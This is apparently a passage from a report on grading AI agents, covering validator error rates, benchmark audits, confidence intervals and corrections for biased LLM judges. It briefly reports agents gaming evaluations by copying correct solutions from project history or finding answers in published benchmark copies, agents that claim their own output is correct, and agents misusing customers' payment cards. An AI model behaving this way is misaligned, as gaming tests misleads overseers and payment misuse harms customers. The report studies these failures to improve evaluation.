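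A wrong card or amount should make the final database differ from the annotated one, so τ-bench would probably have failed these runs anyway. The logs are still useful because they distinguish failures that the score treats alike. An agent that charges someone twice their budget gets the same zero as one that gives up. Kapoor and colleagues present these cases as examples and give no rate, so the cases can't show how often agents misuse cards.

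The search also revealed that the agent's instructions included some of the test's own tasks as worked examples. The examples came from a file in τ-bench's official code. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they excluded its scores. All the payment mistakes above came from the same agent. The leak should have made the tasks easier, so it doesn't explain the mistakes, but a different agent might make more or fewer.

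Other logs revealed grading problems. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. But the software running them included an instruction to mark the attempt as unsuccessful instead. Some agents did so and added an explanation, which the benchmark graded as an answer. A team looking only at scores would have seen wrong answers and missed that these agents were trying to abstain.

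Kapoor and colleagues also report eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In two of the three cases they describe in detail, the agent carried on without using the answer, so an evaluator would have to read how each run ended before calling it a false positive.

A flag for a broken environment needs the same care. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Docent found an obstacle such as a missing software package in 40% of failed runs, but also in 11% of successful ones. An obstacle in the log is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without it.

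To test Docent, people checked samples of the runs it had flagged. They confirmed 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on τ-bench and all 31 on CORE-Bench. These figures measure precision for one kind of behaviour on each benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long logs it hadn't flagged. A search with Docent can therefore show that a benchmark has a problem, but it can't rule one out.

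A surprisingly low score is also a reason to check the validator. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and a researcher then found faults in the grading. The validator had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks had results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, the score rose to 95%. Because the tools changed too, fixing the faults may account for only part of the increase.

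### When auditors disagree

An audit also depends on judgement, and two careful audits of the same tasks can reach different totals. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a review of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace an older test it considered flawed.

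An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI examined in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
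| Software engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

The two procedures must have disagreed on at least 49 tasks. They might have disagreed on more if they had been fully independent. The engineers judged each task on their own before seeing the automatic analysis, but they could use it before choosing a final label.

The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases, but OpenAI's figure refers to the categories of fault that the agents had identified, not to whether the two procedures gave the same verdict on a task.

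The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that are too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common finding for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to spot than overly strict ones, because a test that rejects a working solution gives reviewers a failure to investigate. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions asked for one space when the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. To find a weak test, a reviewer may have to think of a faulty solution that would pass, which is why near misses are fed in.

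OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is a rough midpoint between two reviews of the same selection of tasks. Neither total covers the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so if the filter missed some broken tasks, the true share could be higher than both.

A broken task also doesn't always lower the score. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those 200. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and the model may have guessed requirements that the instructions left out. It may also have copied solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped the test in June after finding that some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

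OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people use. According to The Decoder, one of its coding agents had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The engineers' higher total makes it less likely that OpenAI's own reviewers exaggerated the faults, although OpenAI ran both procedures. If an auditor publishes its verdict and reasons for each task, others can check the disputed tasks and recalculate the scores without them.

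## How far can a small benchmark mislead?

Many agent benchmarks contain few tasks, so their scores can mislead even when the validator never makes a mistake. An agent that completes eight of ten tasks might have completed six or nine of another ten of the same kind, so 80% is only an estimate of how often it would succeed in general.

### Eight successes in ten tasks

A 95% confidence interval turns this uncertainty into a range. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the agent's true success rate. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If the agent completes a share p̂ of n tasks, the interval is

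$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For eight successes in ten, the formula gives a range of 55% to 105%, although no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. If the agent had completed all ten, the square root would be zero and the formula would give exactly 100%, as if the agent never failed.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It asks which true success rates would make the observed result unsurprising, and for each one it uses the spread that this rate would produce. With z = 1.96, the limits are

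$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Eight successes in ten then give an interval of 49% to 94%, and ten in ten give 72% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Because they had set the true success rates, they could count how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it was less reliable with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did badly on small samples.

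Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by assuming every success rate is equally likely. After S successes in N tasks, the Bayesian estimate of the true rate is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For eight successes in ten tasks, this gives an interval of 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

The next table shows how the Wilson interval narrows with more tasks, and what happens if the validator wrongly passed one run.

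| Tasks | Successes | Wilson interval | Interval if one success was really a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 40–89% |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% | 59–88% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 70–86% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% | 77–82% |

On a ten-task benchmark, grading one task incorrectly changes the score by ten percentage points. The score's confidence interval doesn't include this error, since it accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected.

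Small samples are also weak evidence that something never happens. Suppose an agent refuses none of ten harmless requests. If its true refusal rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − r)¹⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% bound because the question is only how high the rate could be. With 30 requests and no refusals, the bound is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 1%. If the validator had missed one refusal among the ten requests, the bound would rise from 26% to 39%.

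### Tasks that pass or fail together

These formulas treat each task as a separate piece of evidence, but benchmark designers often write several tasks from one template, as in WorkBench. An agent that can't handle a template will probably fail most of the tasks built from it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a correction from the social sciences. It changes the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth; a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. If task i scores s_i and the average score is s̄, then

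$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_i - \bar s)(s_j - \bar s)}$$

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same template. When these tasks tend to succeed or fail together, most of the sum's terms are positive and the standard error grows.

A hypothetical benchmark has 30 tasks, made from ten templates with three versions each. An agent passes every version of eight templates and fails every version of the other two. The usual formula, which treats all 30 tasks as independent, gives a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. The formula that clusters tasks by template gives 12.6, the same as for ten independent tasks, because the extra versions add no information about how often the agent succeeds.

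Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller compared the two formulas on data from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test. These are question-answering tests, so the ratios may not apply to agent tasks, but translations of one problem closely resemble versions of one template.

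A correction for clustering can still be too weak when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every size tested.

Evaluations often seem to ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A confidence interval that should extend ten points on each side would then extend only four to six.

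### Running the same tasks again

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Evaluators can reduce this noise by running each task several times, but repetition has a limit. With K runs on each of n tasks, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is

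$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_runs how much the result varies between runs of the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the error that V_runs adds to the benchmark score.

In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. The table applies these values to benchmarks of 30 and 90 tasks.

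| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, three runs each | 90 | 6.8 points |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 90 tasks, one run each | 90 | 5.3 points |

Running 90 different tasks once each measures an agent's success rate as precisely as repeating 30 tasks endlessly. An evaluator who ran 30 tasks three times each but treated the results as 90 independent tasks would report a standard error of 5.3 points instead of 6.8.

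Miller also advises against making a model less random just to get steadier scores. If the model passes one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, removing the randomness might make it always pass the first and always fail the second. Repeated runs would then give the same score, but that score would depend more on which tasks the benchmark included.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

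When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the luck affects both, because a hard task is usually hard for everyone. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the agents on each task and then the standard error of those differences. With ρ for the correlation between their scores,

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

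Suppose agent A completes 24 of 30 tasks and agent B completes 20, all of which A also completed. A leads by 13 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −9 to +35 points, so B could be better. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval to about 1 to 26 points, which seems to confirm that A is better.

The result doesn't show that one agent is better, because all the evidence comes from the four tasks on which they differed. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same agent 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. Consistent with this, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired interval is also unreliable on small samples, and they recommend a paired Bayesian method instead.

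The number of tasks needed to detect a gap can be estimated in advance. Let δ be the gap, ω² the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' chances of success, and σ_A² and σ_B² their run-to-run variances. To detect the gap 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

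In an example with no run-to-run variation, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three points requires 969 questions. The calculation uses 1/9 for ω², but the example's variances and correlation give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. With ω² at 1/12 and σ² values of 1/6, a benchmark of 30 tasks could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more with one run per task, or 23 points with three. Even unlimited runs would lower this only to about 15 points.

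A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, which increases the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Six agents form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one pair showed a significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Comparisons that share an agent aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

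### What a validator's mistakes do to the score

More tasks reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove a validator's errors. Let θ be the agent's true success rate, FNR the validator's false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate. The validator passes most of the successes and some of the failures, so the observed rate p is

$$p = \theta(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{FPR}$$

The table applies this to two judges that Rosset and colleagues tested on their sets of 140 and 106 runs.

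| True success rate | WebVoyager judge, 140 runs (FNR 24%, FPR 45%) | WebVoyager judge, 106 runs (FNR 12%, FPR 60%) | Universal Verifier, 140 runs (FNR 32%, FPR 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 60% | 1% |
| 20% | 51% | 66% | 14% |
| 50% | 61% | 74% | 35% |
| 80% | 70% | 82% | 55% |

With the rates in the first column of results, an agent that never succeeds scores 45%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores only about nine points higher than one that succeeds 20% of the time. The stricter verifier tends to score agents too low instead, but it preserves more of the gap between them.

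Rearranging the equation shows how much of the gap survives:

$$p = \text{FPR} + \theta\,(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})$$

The expression in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The WebVoyager judge has a J of 0.31 on the 140 runs, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 9. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an evaluator using this judge would need roughly ten times as many tasks as one using a perfect validator.

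### Correcting the score

Solving the last equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With the WebVoyager judge's rates, an observed success rate of 51.2% becomes (0.512 − 0.45) / 0.31 = 0.20, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the human labels that shortens it.

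The correction removes the bias but increases the noise. Suppose the judge passes 15 of 30 runs. The corrected success rate is (0.50 − 0.45) / 0.31, or 16%. The standard error of the observed rate is 9 points, and dividing by 0.31 raises it to 29 points. The agent's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 74%, even if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

In practice, the error rates used in the correction are also estimates. The published accuracies imply that the 140 runs contained about 80 successes and 60 failures, so the 45% false positive rate comes from about 60 runs and has a Wilson interval of 33% to 57%. If the true rate were 33%, an observed success rate of 51.2% would be corrected to 42% instead of 20%. If it were above 51.2%, the corrected value would be negative.

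A judge's error rates on one set of tasks may also be wrong for another. With its error rates from the set of 106 runs, the same judge would pass 65.6% of an agent's runs if the true success rate were 20%. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the 140 runs gives 66%, which is no closer to 20%.

### When the error rates differ between agents

A judge's error rates can vary from one agent to another, so rates measured once may not hold for every agent on a leaderboard. Rosset and colleagues measured the errors of Online-Mind2Web's own judge, taking the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. The judge's false positive rate was 23% on runs by the small agent Fara-7B and 49% on runs by an agent built on GPT-5. Its false negative rates were 17% and 24%, respectively.

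That judge passed 62% of the GPT-5 agent's runs. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 48% using its error rates on this agent, but 65% using its error rates on Fara-7B. A stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot because they look more like successes. Some of the difference may also come from the Universal Verifier, which rejects many successful runs, so some runs counted as the other judge's false positives may have been successes.

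*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can even reverse a ranking. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, so the true scores were available. On biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The table shows Fiedler's estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
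|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same correction to both models made the error worse and produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

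PPI++ starts from the human labels instead. It takes the success rate that people found in the labelled answers, then adjusts it if the judge passes more or fewer of the other answers:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and avoids dividing by a tiny J. But people have to label outputs from the model being tested, so each new model needs its own labels. In the biology test, this method correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated its lead.

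A judge that seems equally good on both models can still give a misleading comparison when the models perform similarly. In mathematics, the models were only 0.3 points apart, and the data were consistent with equal values of J. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These results come from multiple-choice questions, but the algebra behind the failures is the same for any pass-or-fail validator, including one that checks refunds or emails.

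Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates with their intervals, the number of labels, whether the agents shared those labels, and how much J differs between agents. When J is low or varies between agents, an evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

### An audit is a sample too

Researchers usually estimate a validator's error rate by having people check some of its verdicts. In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to select 1,777 successful desktop runs for training agents. People then labeled a sample of 100 of these runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 87, which gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 92% for the agreement rate.

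The sample appears to contain only runs that the judge had passed. If so, the 13 disagreements are false positives, though Wei and colleagues describe most of them as borderline. If the interval holds for the whole collection, people would have rejected between about 140 and 370 of the 1,777 runs. A sample of only passed runs can't be used to estimate how many good runs the judge rejected.

An auditor who wants a corrected success rate can sample the passed and failed runs separately. Suppose a validator passes 60% of 1,000 runs. People check 50 of the passed runs and confirm 40, or 80%. They also check 50 of the failed runs and find that 5, or 10%, had succeeded. The estimated success rate is then

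$$0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 52\%$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 59%. This method doesn't divide by J, so a poor validator can't make the estimate explode. It still needs new labels for each agent, and the interval still reflects the 100 runs that people checked more than the 1,000 that the validator graded.

### One average for different kinds of task

Pooling several kinds of task makes a benchmark look larger, but the average then depends on the mix. Suppose two agents have these success rates:

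| Kind of task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 70% |
| Email | 60% | 60% |
| Transactions | 40% | 80% |

Now suppose two evaluators each choose 30 tasks, and each agent performs exactly at these rates.

| Benchmark | Search | Email | Transactions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 tasks | 5 tasks | 5 tasks | 23 of 30 (77%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Second | 10 tasks | 5 tasks | 15 tasks | 18 of 30 (60%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

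The same two agents rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. If w_s is the share of search tasks and w_t the share of transactions, A's lead is 0.2w_s − 0.4w_t, so A scores higher whenever search tasks are more than twice as common as transactions. Both averages are correct, but each shows which agent is better only for a user whose work has the same mix of tasks.

A company can calculate its own average by weighting the success rate for each kind of task by how often it expects that kind, but each rate must be based on enough tasks. In the first benchmark, A completed two of five transactions and B completed four, which give Wilson intervals of 12% to 77% and 38% to 96%. Bowyer and colleagues say the same problem affects large benchmarks with many sub-tasks. Results from different sub-tasks don't come from one common distribution, so the total number of questions can't justify a narrow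 interval.

Validators with different error rates can make the average misleading even when the mix of tasks is right. Suppose half the tasks are searches and half are transactions. Agent C completes 80% of the searches and 40% of the transactions, while agent D does the reverse, so both have a true average of 60%. Code grades the searches perfectly, but the transactions are graded by a judge with the WebVoyager judge's error rates, which rejects 24% of successes and accepts 45% of failures. The measured transaction scores are then 57% for C and 70% for D, which makes C's average 69% and D's 55%. C scores higher because the judge accepts many of its failed transactions and rejects some of D's successful ones.

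### ShellBench's 100 tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people from conflicting notes, messages and saved web pages. It covered 12 models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. In each harness, each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model didn't run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

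Code tests grade ten of the tasks. An LLM judge grades the other 90 against rubrics of 5 to 13 criteria, and a run passes only if it meets every one. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, averaged over the harnesses and effort levels:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Runs passed | 62.5% |
| Tasks passed at least once in three runs | 75.1% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 48.8% |

The second figure is useful for a user who can recognise a bad result and try again, while the third is more relevant when nobody will check the work. If Astra had a 62.5% chance on every task, it would pass 95% of tasks at least once and only 24% every time. The actual results are much closer together, so Astra must nearly always pass many of the tasks and nearly always fail many others.

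The three figures also show how much repeating each task can help. Let q be the agent's chance of passing a given task. The average of q is 0.625, the average of q³ is 0.488, and the average of (1 − q)³ is 1 − 0.751, or 0.249. Because (1 − q)³ = 1 − 3q + 3q² − q³, the average of q² must be about 0.537. The variance between tasks is then 0.537 − 0.625², or 0.147, and the average variance between runs of a task is 0.625 − 0.537, or 0.088.

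By Miller's formula, the standard error for 100 tasks is 4.8 points with one run each, 4.2 with three, and 3.8 with unlimited runs. Averaging over five harnesses and three effort levels, with three attempts at each combination, gives 45 runs per task. That removes nearly all the run-to-run noise, but the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks remains. A cautious 95% interval for Astra's 62.5% is therefore about 55% to 70%. The published table gives figures such as "62.4 ± 2.5" for Astra in one harness, but the second number is the spread between the three attempts and doesn't account for the choice of tasks.

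Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%, and only 1.1 points separate the top three models. A paired comparison would be more precise than separate intervals, but probably still not precise enough to rank them. When Koc and colleagues compared how often Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon broke safety criteria on the same tasks, the 95% interval for the difference extended about five points either way. The leaders' order also depends on the harness. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Fable in one and 7.6 points behind in another. The gap between Astra and GPT-6 Luna, which passed 18.8% of runs, is far too large to be due to chance.

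An interval also can't correct for how the tasks were chosen. The designers started from more than ten million real requests, which is a better basis than most benchmarks have. They then reviewed draft tasks for difficulty and fairness using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the models they later ranked. If reviewers dropped tasks that these two models completed easily, the remaining tasks could put both models at a disadvantage.

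Scores and rankings also depend on the rubrics. In the restaurant task, the agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files behind its decision. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and on out-of-date information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Sol overtook Fable. Among the harnesses, Codex moved from fourth to first and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth. OpenClaw had originally led the second-placed harness by 0.01 points, and the OpenClaw Foundation helped run the study.

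### From one criterion to a whole task

Koc and colleagues tested the judge by asking people to grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. The people agreed with the judge on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9%, Wilson interval 86% to 93%), with a kappa of 0.75.

A run's grade depends on all of its criteria, so errors can accumulate. If the judge is right 89.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it grades every criterion correctly is

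$$0.899^5 \approx 0.59$$

for the smallest rubrics, which have five criteria. With eight criteria, close to the median of 7.5, it falls to 43%, and with 13 it is 25%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about the final grade. A run that misses two criteria still fails if the judge marks only one of them as failed, so the grade can be right even when the judge is wrong about a criterion. Errors may also cluster in a few confusing runs, leaving more of the others free of mistakes. The sample also seems to have included more failed criteria than normal, since the judge had failed 17 of its 101 safety criteria, compared with 6% of safety criteria in the full results. People confirmed 94% of the judge's passes but only 80% of its fails, so agreement on a typical set of criteria could be higher than 89.9%.

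Under all-or-nothing grading, a judge that is too strict also distorts grades more than one that is too lenient. One wrong "fail" is enough to fail a run that meets every criterion, while a wrong "pass" changes the grade only if the run has no other failed criterion.

Koc and colleagues have no human grades for whole runs, but they had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly. Six submissions, or 15% (Wilson interval 7% to 29%), received both a pass and a fail. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which also came third in the ranking. Having people grade complete submissions without knowing which model produced them could show how often whole-run grades are wrong and whether the judge favours its own model.

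## Why is there no general method?

A general method would decide whether an agent had succeeded on any request, in any run. The validators that have worked best so far depend on something people prepared for one task, such as a current fare, the facts an email must state, or an annotated database. Even the Universal Verifier, the strongest candidate for web tasks, generates a new rubric for every request.

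There are four plausible explanations. To help separate them, suppose that every website, mailbox and database had the same interface, kept a complete record of changes, and could be reset to its starting state after each run. Any explanation that still applied would describe a limit on grading itself, and the others would describe engineering gaps.

| Explanation | Would perfect engineering remove it? | What would remain |
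|---|---|---|
| Environments have no common interface | Yes | Nothing |
| The deciding evidence lies in different places | Mostly | Facts that no system records |
| Requests leave success underspecified | No | Preferences the user never stated |
| Nobody can list every acceptable outcome and side effect | No | A judgement about each unforeseen change |

### Incompatible interfaces

*Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay on testing general-purpose agents, compares the interfaces of several benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent sends messages and calls tools. In WebArena it clicks and types, and in TerminalBench it enters commands on a Linux computer. An agent built for one can't attempt the others without extra software. Benchmarks also record success differently. SWE-bench, a programming test, marks a task as "resolved", AppWorld has a field called "success", and τ-bench gives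 a reward of 1.

An agent's interface can also affect what counts as misconduct. The essay points out that τ-bench forbids messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which suits a chat model but not an agent that acts by writing programs. Some of the violations in *Willful Disobedience* may therefore have been mismatches between the rule and the agent's interface rather than mistreatment of the customer.

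Model providers' interfaces add further incompatibilities. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface returns an error for a loosely defined type of tool input that Google's accepts. An agent could therefore fail a refund task because the provider rejected the refund tool's description before the model received the customer's request.

Grading would still be a problem even if perfect engineering removed all these obstacles. With a common interface, an evaluator could use the same command to read the recorded reason for a cancellation at any shop, but would still have to decide whether "no longer needed" was an acceptable reason for the kettle order.

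### Scattered evidence

The evidence is in the agent's reply for the flight task, in the sent folder for the invoice, and in the payment records for the refund. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge gains from seeing more of the evidence. The benchmark has 281 tasks based on real work sessions with the OpenClaw assistant. The paper compared two LLM judges with human labels on one case per task. The first judge saw the task, the rubric and the agent's final output. The second also saw summaries of the tool calls, other records of the run, and the results of the code checks written for that task.

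| Measure | Final output only | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Rate of wrongly marking a task as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Rate of missing that a task was done | 64.9% | 12.3% |

The labels also distinguished partial, failed, unclear and missing results, which made agreement harder to reach than with a simple pass or fail. The difference is still very large, and giving a judge access to records is an engineering problem.

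The comparison can't show how well a judge would do from complete records alone, because the second judge also received the results of checks that somebody had prepared for each task. A fairer test of a general method would leave out those results and keep everything else the same.

Some evidence is not recorded anywhere. If Priya learned of Tom's illness in a conversation, nothing in her mailbox would show that she already knew.

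### Preferences that nobody stated

The request "Email Priya the corrected invoice" doesn't specify whether a PDF is acceptable if the original was a spreadsheet. Even perfect engineering can't recover a preference that the user never expressed. The evaluator can ask the user, let the agent ask, or rewrite the request to specify the format, but each of these resolves the ambiguity for that task only.

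Even within a single profession, one grading method may not suit every task. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 62 tasks, from looking up figures to writing open-ended analysis. They found the tasks too varied for one set of criteria, so they chose the criteria and their weights separately for each task. They could compare all three agents on correctness for only 50 of the tasks.

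Even a judge as capable as a person would need information specific to each task. People can grade almost any everyday task, but to grade the refund they need the shop's policy, and to grade the invoice they need to know which file is the corrected one. A better judge would make fewer mistakes with this information and could guess some of it, but somebody would still have to supply the rest.

### The test-oracle problem

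Software testers have long faced a similar difficulty. They use the term "oracle" for any means of telling whether a program's output is correct, so a validator is an oracle for an agent's run. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers often have no oracle, or could get one only with impractical effort. If a program calculates something that people can't calculate any other way, they have no correct answer to compare with its output.

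*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways to test a program when it is hard to tell whether its output is correct. Testers can write a formal specification, or look for failures that need no specification, such as a crash. They can also check whether two outputs are related as they should be, which is called metamorphic testing. For any angle x, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so a program that gives two different values has an error even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.

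An evaluator could do the same with fares. The cheapest flight of any kind can't cost more than the cheapest direct flight on the same date. If an agent reports £195 for the cheapest flight and £187.40 for the cheapest direct one, the evaluator knows without an answer key that at least one answer is wrong. But both answers could be wrong and still satisfy the rule, so such checks find some errors without establishing success.

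Listing an agent's possible side effects is the hardest part of the problem. Even with perfect records of every change, an evaluator wouldn't know which changes were proper. Suppose cancelling the kettle order also restored a discount voucher and removed some loyalty points. A shop might want both changes, one of them or neither. An evaluator who hadn't expected them would have to find out after the run which ones the shop wanted.

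Software testing is a poor analogy for grading agents because a program usually has one specification that covers all its inputs. For example, a tester can check a sorting program on any list by confirming that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. An agent in effect receives a new specification with each request, so a check written for refunds can't be used to grade work on invoices.

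In Weyuker's problem, a correct output usually exists, but the tester doesn't know it. For the fare of "about £187", no correct verdict exists until someone decides how much precision the user needs. Agents, unlike ordinary programs, also often write a paragraph claiming that their output is correct, and LLM judges sometimes accept this claim.

### Do the proposed frameworks define success?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that researchers need a unified framework because differences in prompts, memory, tools and environments make scores impossible to compare. Under this framework, every agent would run in the same software, and every environment would be a fixed, versioned copy. Benchmarks would also share a set of measures and a list of failure types.

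This would make comparisons fairer, but each task would still need its own criteria for success. The proposal requires every instruction to come with a correct answer or a set of rules. For tasks that change a database, it recommends τ-bench's method of replaying a reference solution and comparing the results. Benchmarks that adopted this method could have the same faults, such as rejecting acceptable outcomes that the annotator hadn't listed.

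The proposed measures leave a similar choice open. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend using pass@k with the same k for every benchmark. Pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Fixing k makes the scores comparable, but somebody still has to decide whether one success in k attempts is good enough for a user who wants one refund.

The essay from ICLR Blogposts sorts existing evaluations into five levels of generality:

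| Level | What it allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
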